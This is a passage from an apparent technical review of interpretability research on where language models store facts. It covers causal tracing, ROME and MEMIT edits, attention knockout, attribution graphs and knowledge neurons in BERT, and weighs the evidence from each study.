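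Only Fact Forcing showed a noticeable positive link, and only with fine-tuning. With ROME the increase was 0.3 points. In Fact Forcing, as in tracing, the model has to produce the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Fact Amplification has the same goal but leaves the subject intact, so the noise must account for the difference in results. Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did. Tracing was almost useless for predicting success at erasing a fact, the problem for which the fact's location should matter most.

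### Why edits can work at other layers

One reading is that tracing gives the wrong layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) adds some support with examples in which the traced layer changes with the prompt's wording. For the Eiffel Tower, tracing picked layer 16 when the name was followed by "is in the middle of" and layer 20 when it was followed by "remains the most iconic structure in". Both prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so in a decoder-only model the clean activations at the end of the name are identical, and the model cannot be looking up the tower in a different layer at that token. The shift must come from how later components use the information, or from the instability of a single peak. A few examples don't show how common such shifts are, but they are a reason not to treat a peak as the place where a fact is stored.

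Hase and colleagues prefer another interpretation, that tracing measures where activations carry information that affects the answer, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter that answer. These locations need not match, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle". Editing a sixth layer so that it adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" could override all five without changing their weights. ROME is well suited to making such an edit because it searches for whatever vector produces the new answer. On this interpretation, tracing may still describe recall correctly, but successful edits do not confirm that it does.

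Hase and colleagues also suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLP layers are interchangeable. If Hase and colleagues' suggestion is right, an edit will work at many layers, so its success at one layer doesn't show that the original fact was stored there. But they note that later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream. They cite work on reordering layers to show that arbitrary swaps do great damage, though Meng and colleagues had cited the same work to support their conjecture.

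The idea that edits override old facts led to a way of undoing the edits. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size, and removed the largest. In GPT-2 XL, removing the 11 largest restored the original answer for 94.5% of ROME edits. The best results were 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. The method needs no information about the edited fact.

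This shows that ROME leaves most of what the model used for the old answer in place. It is weaker evidence about where the old fact was stored, because ROME adds an update to an existing matrix, and removing that update must restore the model regardless of where it stored the fact. How much the update stands out in the edited matrix is more informative. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component of the edited matrix was almost parallel to the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

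### The token position

Causal tracing has been more useful for choosing which token to edit than for choosing which layer. Hase and colleagues accept that it helped to identify the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence than the existing comparison of averages.

This success also has a simpler explanation. An edit at "Space" could affect other names that begin the same way. After the name, the activations also reflect the wording of the question, so an edit there may not carry over to paraphrases. The last token of the name would therefore be the best place to edit even if the model stored the fact elsewhere.

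Park and Jo's masked diffusion models, in which every token of the name can use the whole name, provide a partial check. MEMIT edits still worked best at the last token of the name, but they also worked well at the first and were much less effective at tokens after the name. This is roughly what one would expect if an edit mainly needs a key that identifies the subject. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the layers identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits.

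### Finer localisation and harder tests

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argued that the negative result applies to a particular kind of localisation. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it may give higher scores to the components that extract and format an answer and miss those that look up the fact. Editing the extraction step could change the model's answer to one type of question while leaving the fact accessible through another type.

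To find the lookup step, the researchers used facts about which sport an athlete plays. They trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer and selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Probes could not do this for CounterFact because its answers do not fall into a few categories, so the researchers used path patching, which patches only the connection from one component to another. They first found the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLP layers that contribute most to the answer through those components.

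They edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only the selected components. They kept the number of trainable parameters the same for tracing, lookup and random selections. Edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Edits to the lookup layers did better in three harder tests, after the researchers had changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes:

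- **Multiple choice.** The edited models chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited at other locations.
- **Relearning.** The researchers retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the removed knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.
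- **Probes.** After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the old sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. They could do so far less often after edits to the lookup layers.

The multiple-choice result is the strongest evidence, because the researchers did not use that format to choose the layers. Lookup edits to CounterFact facts also did best on multiple-choice questions. The probe result is partly circular, since the researchers used probes to choose the layers for the sports facts. The relearning test distinguished the methods only for this set of athletes. On CounterFact, no edited model relearned much, and when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, all the edited models relearned it easily, since half the players are enough to reveal the rule. In that task, the locations also performed about equally well, except that lookup layers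 did slightly better on multiple choice.

The disagreement with Hase and colleagues is therefore narrower than it looks. They tested edits mainly on the edited prompt and close paraphrases, where editing almost any layer works. Harder tests can distinguish locations that perform equally well on those prompts. But Guo and colleagues compared methods of choosing components, not how strongly individual facts were localised, so they did not show that a higher lookup score for a fact predicts a better edit of it.

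### Edits at random locations

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether successfully editing a behavior at some location is evidence that the behavior is localized there. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, uses probes to select 16 heads and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the result with edits to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads made the answers more truthful and informative, while editing most of the random sets had almost no effect.

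The method derives the added vectors from the same activations as the probes, so it may work badly at heads where the probes work badly. This could weaken the result as evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness, though it would be good evidence by the usual standard. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location by training a small weight change, restricted to the chosen heads, to make truthful answers more probable than false ones.

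With these stronger edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training the attention output matrices throughout the model, and so did many of the random sets. The researchers then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the full training, though none of the five had a high probe accuracy. Several separate heads can thus control the behaviour, so a successful edit at one head does not show that it is the only one that can.

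The experiment studied a broad behaviour and attention heads, so it does not rule out that individual facts are located in particular MLP layers. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of given answers. Experiments with ROME need a control too, because an edit supports a claim about location only if equally strong edits elsewhere do worse. Hase and colleagues found that ROME could rewrite a fact at almost any layer.

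### Choosing layers in 2026

Editing methods still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026), for example, traces six models and, in each, edits the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested how well such choices work in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They edited each fact at every layer with a revised version of ROME, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset.

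The single layer worked nearly as well in most cases. On CounterFact, its accuracy on the edited prompts was at most 1.3 percentage points lower. The largest reported gaps, 6.4 points for GPT-2 XL and 7.6 for Gemma 3, were on WikiBio, a dataset with longer texts. The best layers were similar across datasets but differed between models. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters more than where tracing places an individual fact.

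Datta and colleagues found that layers selected by averaging tracing results over many facts work better for editing than random layers, though often not as well as the best layer. For GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, edits at the traced layer had an accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 82.6% at the best single layer. Their own method takes the gradient of the loss for the old answer and for the new one, and selects the layer whose weights give the largest dot product between the two gradients. Edits at the layer it selected were 74.8% accurate. The method selects a layer by how similarly its weights affect both answers, without determining where the model stores the old fact.

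None of these comparisons has an independent record of where the fact was originally stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one localisation method to check another would be circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. Its testbed fixes which parameters will store a piece of knowledge before the model is trained on the data, so researchers can compare the location a method identifies with the known one.

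## Factual recall re-examined: attention, many partial contributions and features

Edits can succeed at many layers, so their success could not settle where a model stores a fact. Other researchers studied how information gets from the subject's name to the answer in unedited models. In Meng and colleagues' account, the middle MLP layers recall the fact and attention copies it to the end of the prompt. Later experiments mostly confirmed this order, but they also showed that attention heads do some of the recall and that the answer is often a sum of several partial contributions.

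### Blocking attention between chosen positions

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. Their method, attention knockout, cuts the connection between chosen positions:

1. Choose a position that receives information, such as the last token of the prompt, and the positions it should no longer read, such as the subject's tokens.
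2. In every head of a range of layers, set the attention scores between them to minus infinity. The softmax turns these scores into weights of zero.
3. Let the model run as usual and measure how far the probability of its original answer falls.

Causal tracing tests where a state carries useful information, whereas knockout tests which layers move that information. Geva and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could cross in the next. Some information may still have crossed in layers before the blocked range.

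Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

To see what the subject's last token contains, the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to its residual stream after each layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". On average, the share of these tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words, rose to almost 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing ten early MLP layers at that position cut the share in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while zeroing attention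 layers cut it by less than 30%.

The researchers then applied the unembedding matrix to what each layer adds at the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's answer was the top token for at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In the subject's residual stream, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at that stage, so the attention heads did more than pass on the most prominent content.

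Geva and colleagues thus describe recall in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the subject's last token with many properties of the subject.
2. Attention brings the relation to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested property from the subject's last token.

This account agrees with causal tracing about the role of the subject's last token and the late transfer to the end of the prompt. But it places more of the enrichment in the early MLP layers and attributes the selection of the answer to attention. The second step is new, since causal tracing did not corrupt the relation in the prompt.

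Some heads may even store facts. Geva and colleagues expanded each head's value and output matrices into a table mapping tokens to tokens, much as Elhage and colleagues had done. In 30.2% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, the answer was among the top ten entries for one of the subject's tokens in at least one head's table. In GPT-J the figure was 39.3%. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the tables use token embeddings, while the heads read the enriched residual stream.

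In principle, either attention or MLP layers can select the fact to recall. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives one mathematical construction in which attention is uniform and an MLP selects the fact, and another that has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation. The architecture alone therefore does not determine how a trained model divides this selection between attention and MLP layers.

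### Answers as sums of partial contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at extraction in Pythia-2.8b, using a small handwritten set of facts. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could split its direct effect on the answer's logit into one part from the subject tokens and one from the relation tokens. They called a head a subject head or a relation head if that part was on average more than ten times the other, and a mixed head otherwise.

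On the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", these components contribute different things:

- **Subject heads** raise the logits of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** raise the logits of many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **MLP layers** at the last position also raise countries in general, without favouring the right one.

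The model answers "Italy" because both the subject and the relation support it. Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components independently raise the right answer's score, differ in which other answers they raise, and together favour the right answer even where one alone would not. They give the example of a model that could identify multiples of 6 by adding 1 for even numbers, adding 1 for multiples of 3 and subtracting 1.5 from every number. The total is 0.5 for multiples of 6 and negative for all other numbers, although neither test is enough by itself.

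Subject heads often extract properties that are irrelevant to the relation in the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raised the score for "basketball". This complicates the third step in Geva and colleagues' account, in which the last position uses the relation to select the right property. In Pythia, part of that selection happens only when the separate contributions are added together. The two accounts overlap, though, because the relation can also influence where some subject heads attend.

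Additivity may also explain why, in the knockout experiments, attention still produced the answer for 30.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts even when the last position could not attend to the subject. Relation heads might sometimes favour the right answer by chance, or information about the subject might already have reached the relation's tokens. Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of the latter in Pythia.

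Activation patching can easily miss relation heads because they do nearly the same thing in both runs when only the subject changes. Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads and found no average loss in performance. This shows that the heads' contribution hardly depends on the subject, but the model may still need that contribution.

The researchers found similar mechanisms in brief checks of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. They counted an answer as correct if its logit was among the ten highest, so their dataset includes some facts for which the correct answer was not the model's top prediction.

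Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, found a separate relation signal in newer models. They trained probes on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to identify which of five relations a text expressed, just before the model produced the object. Probes on the outputs of individual heads were 90 to 91% accurate. Accuracy was about 65% when the probes used only the part of these outputs that came from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the relation must therefore come from other tokens, though probes cannot show that the models use it.

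### Trying to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

None of these experiments explains how MLP layers turn a name into facts. In *Fact Finding* (2023), a team at Google DeepMind tried to work this out for one narrow task, in which Pythia-2.8b names the sport of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. Using path patching and ablation, they reduced the computation to three parts:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the parts of the name together at its last token. For names of two tokens, this amounts roughly to adding two vectors.
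2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the result into a vector from which a linear function can read the sport.
3. Attention heads, above all head 20 in layer 16, read the sport and raise its logit.

The simplified circuit kept most of the full model's accuracy, which was 100% because the team had selected athletes whose sport the model knew. Replacing the third part with a linear classifier computed from head 20's weights lowered accuracy to 98%. The team then also removed the text before the name and replaced attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. With these changes, accuracy was 85% when the lookup stopped at layer 6 and up to 94% when it included more MLP layers.

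The team had located the lookup in five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not explain how those neurons perform it. One hypothesis was that single neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" in one step. But the neurons that directly affected the sport already received inputs that depended on the combination, so earlier neurons had already partly combined the names. Another hypothesis was that the first few layers give each name a nearly unique code, unrelated to the sport, which later layers look up. If so, a probe for the sport should fail in those first layers, but its accuracy improved steadily through them.

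The Google DeepMind team attributed the failure to the nature of memorisation. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for does not help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. A network that recognises images can build on general features such as edges, but a list of unrelated facts has no such intermediate steps. A neuron might have the value 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge without representing any concept they share. Each neuron is then a small lookup table, and the network adds up thousands of them. A full list of these tables would describe the computation exactly, but it would be no easier to understand than the list of facts.

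This argument is plausible, but it does not rule out a simpler explanation. The team acknowledged that recalling a person's sport is not pure memorisation, because a surname alone gives some clue, and perhaps so does a name's cultural origin. They also considered other kinds of structure, such as neurons that act as many independent weak classifiers, but knew of no efficient way to search through such hypotheses.

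Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, constructed MLPs that store chosen facts, rather than looking for facts in a trained model. Such constructions show how an MLP could store facts, though a trained model may do it differently.

### Attribution graphs and a two-step fact

Patching a head or layer changes everything that component is doing, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built a replacement model from features, smaller units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers with only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt,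 they keep the original attention patterns fixed and add error terms for whatever the features miss. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and an attribution graph shows the most important ones. Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers still have to test it by intervening on the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

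One successful case was the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and others that favour capital cities in general together promote "Austin". This resembles the additive mechanism in Pythia, with an extra recall step before it. The graph also has a path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

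Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still mentioned Dallas, this is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state.

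The fixed attention patterns are a serious limitation for studying recall, because the graph shows what information the heads move but not why they attend to a particular token, which is part of what Geva and colleagues wanted to explain. The replacement model is also approximate. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder and no error terms gave the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts.

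A transcoder can also match a model's behaviour using different steps from the model's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps. Such an error would hide the Texas step rather than invent it, but it could create the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, other groups have since reproduced on open models many of the findings from attribution graphs.

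Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited facts in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT and compared attribution graphs from before and after the edits. When they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the features that disappeared from the graph were mostly at the last position of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25. These disappearances may be downstream effects of the edit, so they do not show where the model stored the fact.

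Across 24 edits, Friedman and Song activated the top 5% of newly appearing features in the unedited model. This raised the new answer's logit, relative to the average logit, by 9.98. Activating the same number of features chosen by their overall influence raised it by 5.90. The two ways of choosing features worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer. The transcoder, which other researchers had trained on the unedited model, described the model less accurately on edited prompts.

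### Several layers and backup paths

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers need to process the subject's name in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model and a search based on activation patching:

1. Run "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and copy the state at the name after one layer into all higher layers. Find the lowest layer at which the model still answers "German".
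2. Starting from the name's embedding, skip as many layers as possible below that point. Give the skipped layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English".
3. If the answer remains "German", treat the skipped layers as unnecessary. Continue from the next layer that is needed.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which the name needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
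| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |

The early end points agree with Geva and colleagues' emphasis on early layers. But most of these prompts put the relation before the name, so the state at the name can already reflect the question. This is impossible in "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the name comes first. The search also keeps or skips whole layers, so it cannot separate the role of attention from that of the MLPs. Choe and colleagues found that these roles differ between LLaMA and Qwen models.

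The alternative paths were longer and ended around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits succeed by changing any step the computation needs, even if the fact is not stored there. They caution that the models may not use the alternative paths in ordinary runs. The search is also greedy, so it probably misses other paths.

Recall also does not always pass through a single completed state. When the researchers supplied only the final state at the name to the higher layers and replaced everything below it with activations from the other prompt, the right answer disappeared in 44.5% of cases for LLaMA and 56.1% for Qwen. In those cases, later tokens also needed information from earlier states at the name.

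When many layers each contribute a little, patching results can depend on how many layers are patched at once. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that patching ten layers at a time in LLaDA-8B produced two peaks in the effect at the subject's tokens, in layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. Patching single layers produced a large effect only for attention in layer 0 (about 0.23), and no MLP layer in either range exceeded about 0.03. The paper concludes that the later peak is a sum of small, redundant contributions, not a second place of retrieval.

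Small single-layer effects alone cannot justify that conclusion, because the early MLP layers had them too. The evidence for the early site comes from combining components. MLP layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78, and adding attention in layer 0, which had an effect of 0.24 by itself, raised it to 0.94. The study interprets this increase as a sign that the MLP layers depend on the output of attention. But the separate effects add up to 1.02, slightly more than the joint effect, so these numbers would also fit two largely independent contributions.

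## Knowledge neurons in BERT (2021): scoring single neurons with gradients

Most of the factual recall experiments described so far intervened on whole layers or attention heads. In 2021, a year before causal tracing, researchers at Peking University and Microsoft tried to trace facts to a few individual neurons in BERT. Their method, knowledge attribution, scores each neuron by adding up gradients of the answer's probability. It builds on an earlier account of what MLP neurons do.

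### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP layer has almost the same form as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. Without bias terms, its output is:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the layer's input, f is the nonlinear function, and the sum runs over the neurons. Each neuron's input weights are its key kᵢ, its output weights are its value vᵢ, and f(kᵢ · x) is its activation. In ROME, by contrast, a key is the whole list of neuron activations that a subject produces.

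To find out what these memories contain, the researchers studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that most activated each one. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes", while those in layers 10 to 16 were more often topics, such as television shows.

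The researchers also multiplied each value by the output embedding matrix to see which token it favours most. They compared this token with the token that followed the text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, so keys and values are clearly related there, although most neurons still did not match.

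This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not change any neuron's activation. The 25 strongest examples also provide little evidence about what a neuron does at ordinary levels of activation. Other results from the same study suggest that single neurons rarely determine the output. A typical text activated 10 to 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. When a neuron's top token matched the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

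### Knowledge attribution

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for individual facts in BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. BERT predicts a masked word from the text on both sides of it, so they gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

Let w̄ be a neuron's activation on the prompt, and let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value w instead. If P′ is the derivative of P, the neuron's score is:

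score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

This is an application of integrated gradients, the method that Meng and colleagues later compared with causal tracing. Here the baseline is an activation of zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps:

score ≈ (w̄ / 20) Σₖ P′(k w̄ / 20), for k = 1 to 20

A single gradient can badly underestimate a neuron's importance. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 2w)), where w is the neuron's activation. The probability is 98.2% at the actual activation of 3 and 11.9% at zero. But the curve is almost flat near 3, so the gradient there multiplied by the activation is only 0.11. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 3 gives 0.86, the full difference between the two probabilities, and the 20-step sum gives 0.85.

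For a single neuron, the integral always equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from zero ablation. Gradients save time because one computation gives the derivatives for all neurons at once. Applying the formula to one neuron at a time would take about 737,000 gradient computations per prompt, but Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, so they must have scaled many neurons together. The scores then split the joint effect of zeroing the whole group among its neurons, and a neuron's score can differ from the effect of ablating it alone.

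The full search has four steps:

1. Write several differently worded prompts for the same fact.
2. Score every neuron on each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass step 3 on more than a certain share of the prompts.

The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to wording or grammar, since these should differ between paraphrases. Dai and colleagues call the rest knowledge neurons.

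The researchers started the share in step 4 at 70%, then adjusted it for each relation, such as "capital", by 5 percentage points at a time until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore a result of this tuning and not a finding about BERT. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues repeated the search with the share fixed at 70%, and the average number of neurons ranged from 0.2 for one relation to 29 for another.

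### Results on BERT

Dai and colleagues ran the search on 27,738 facts from 34 relations, using 253,448 prompts. Most of the neurons they found were in the top layers. As a baseline, they repeated the search using each neuron's activation as its score.

| | Knowledge attribution | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
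| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability when the neurons are set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when their activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative, so a 29.03% drop would lower a probability of 50% to about 35%. Most of the probability remains without the knowledge neurons, so other parts of the model must also support the answer.

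The drop is also partly a result of the selection method, which picks neurons because lowering their activations lowers the probability. Doubling the activations is a better test, since it takes them outside the range used for scoring. The baseline is weak because a neuron can be very active without affecting the answer.

The researchers also tested the neurons on new text from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the text mentioned both the subject and the answer and the answer was masked. It was 0.019 when the text mentioned the subject, but not necessarily the answer, and random words were masked. This shows that the neurons respond beyond the original prompts, but the two sets of texts differed in both their content and which words were masked. The neurons might respond whenever the missing word is "Dublin", whether or not the text is about capitals. Some examples count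 against this explanation. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin the "capital and largest city" of Ireland, and 1.27 on one calling it an iconic destination. But these were the extreme cases for a few selected facts.

### Editing with knowledge neurons

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues edited the values of about four of its knowledge neurons. If t is the embedding of the old answer and t′ that of the new one, the edit is:

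new value = old value − t + 8t′

They tried this on ten facts per relation. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and the old answer stopped being the top prediction in 48.5%. Editing the same number of random neurons displaced the old answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the new one.

The comparison shows that the choice of neuron matters, but not that the selected neurons had stored the old fact. The edit writes the new answer directly into the vector a neuron adds, so it can work on any neuron that is active enough at the blank. Random neurons may often be almost inactive there, so neurons with similar activations but low attribution scores would have been a better control.

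Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by setting the values of 20 neurons to zero. For place of birth, this roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the answers, from 1,450 to 2,996. Perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%. For work location, perplexity rose by 141.2% on that relation and by 10.1% on others.

The method did worse on GPT-2 XL. When Meng and colleagues compared editing methods on CounterFact, it scored 35.6 overall, compared with 30.5 for the unedited model and 89.2 for ROME. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

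### Top layers or middle layers

Knowledge attribution pointed to the top layers of BERT, while causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Much of this conflict comes from the different token positions the researchers examined. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the masked position, where BERT predicts the answer. Causal tracing tested every position, and its early site is at the last token of the subject. If a middle-layer neuron in BERT retrieved "Dublin" at the word "Ireland", knowledge attribution could not have found it.

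In causal tracing, the largest effects at the prediction's position were also in the upper layers. They appeared to come mainly from attention, but Niu and colleagues also saw a weaker effect of MLP layers at that position when they repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL. The two results are therefore compatible. Middle layers could retrieve information at the subject, and neurons in the top layers could help turn it into a particular word at the blank. Testing this would require scoring BERT's neurons at the subject's position as well.

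The threshold of 0.2 times the highest score may also favour the top layers. Neurons there act on the output almost directly, so a few of them can have high scores. Many neurons in lower layers could each contribute a little and all fall below the threshold. The models also differ, since BERT, unlike GPT-2, can use words after the subject when it processes the subject.

### Grammatical number in two neurons

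Niu and colleagues asked whether knowledge neurons are specific to facts. They applied the same search to grammar, using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence each. One set contains 1,000 pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The researchers put each of the set's 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun into all 1,000 sentences and searched BERT for neurons that support the right determiner.

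Neuron 1094 in layer 9 (counting from 0) was a knowledge neuron for every combination with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 was one for 75 to 93% of the combinations with "this" or "that", and for none with the plural forms.

Niu and colleagues selected the final two neurons partly by hand. A neuron in layer 11 appeared in at least 90% of the singular combinations, but also in 3% of those with "these". They excluded it because suppressing it had no clear effect on number.

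The plural neuron's effect extended to words the search had not used. Setting it to zero made "two", "both" and "several" less probable before plural nouns and made most singular determiners more probable. But it also made "scattered" less probable, a word that can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The effect on "scattered" supports this, though a neuron that represents plural meaning could also make "scattered" more likely.

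Suppressing the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice between the correct and incorrect determiner. The share of correct choices fell from 100% to 94.8%, and in three similar sets it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. The neurons influence grammatical number, but the rest of the model usually chooses the correct determiner without them.

The neurons for grammar were in the same top layers of BERT as those for facts. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the same mechanism may handle both. But the shared location may reflect the method, which examines only the position of the prediction. Any neuron there that favours a particular word is likely to be in the upper layers.

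They also measured how similar the pattern of neuron scores was across prompts, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In BERT, the similarity was 0.55 to 0.67 for prompt sets on determiners and nouns, within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for factual relations. In GPT-2, it was 0.15 to 0.24 for the determiner and noun sets and at least 0.27 for every factual relation, so these sets resemble the factual relations less than they do in BERT.

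Causal tracing shows a clearer difference between facts and grammar. In GPT-2 XL, the average over many facts again had an early MLP site and a late attention site. This division disappeared for determiner-noun agreement. For subject-verb agreement, MLP layers had their largest effect in layers 30 to 35, after attention peaked at around layer 25. Niu and colleagues stress that many individual facts also lack the two-site pattern, but the averages still differ, which counts against their suggestion of a shared mechanism.

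### Reversed and synonymous statements

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. The edited models gave the new answer to the edited prompt in 96 to 100% of cases, but did much worse on two new tests that require the model to draw a simple consequence from the edit.

- **Symmetry.** After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". GPT-2 XL still answered "Italy". The researchers built this test from 937 facts about capitals, in both directions.
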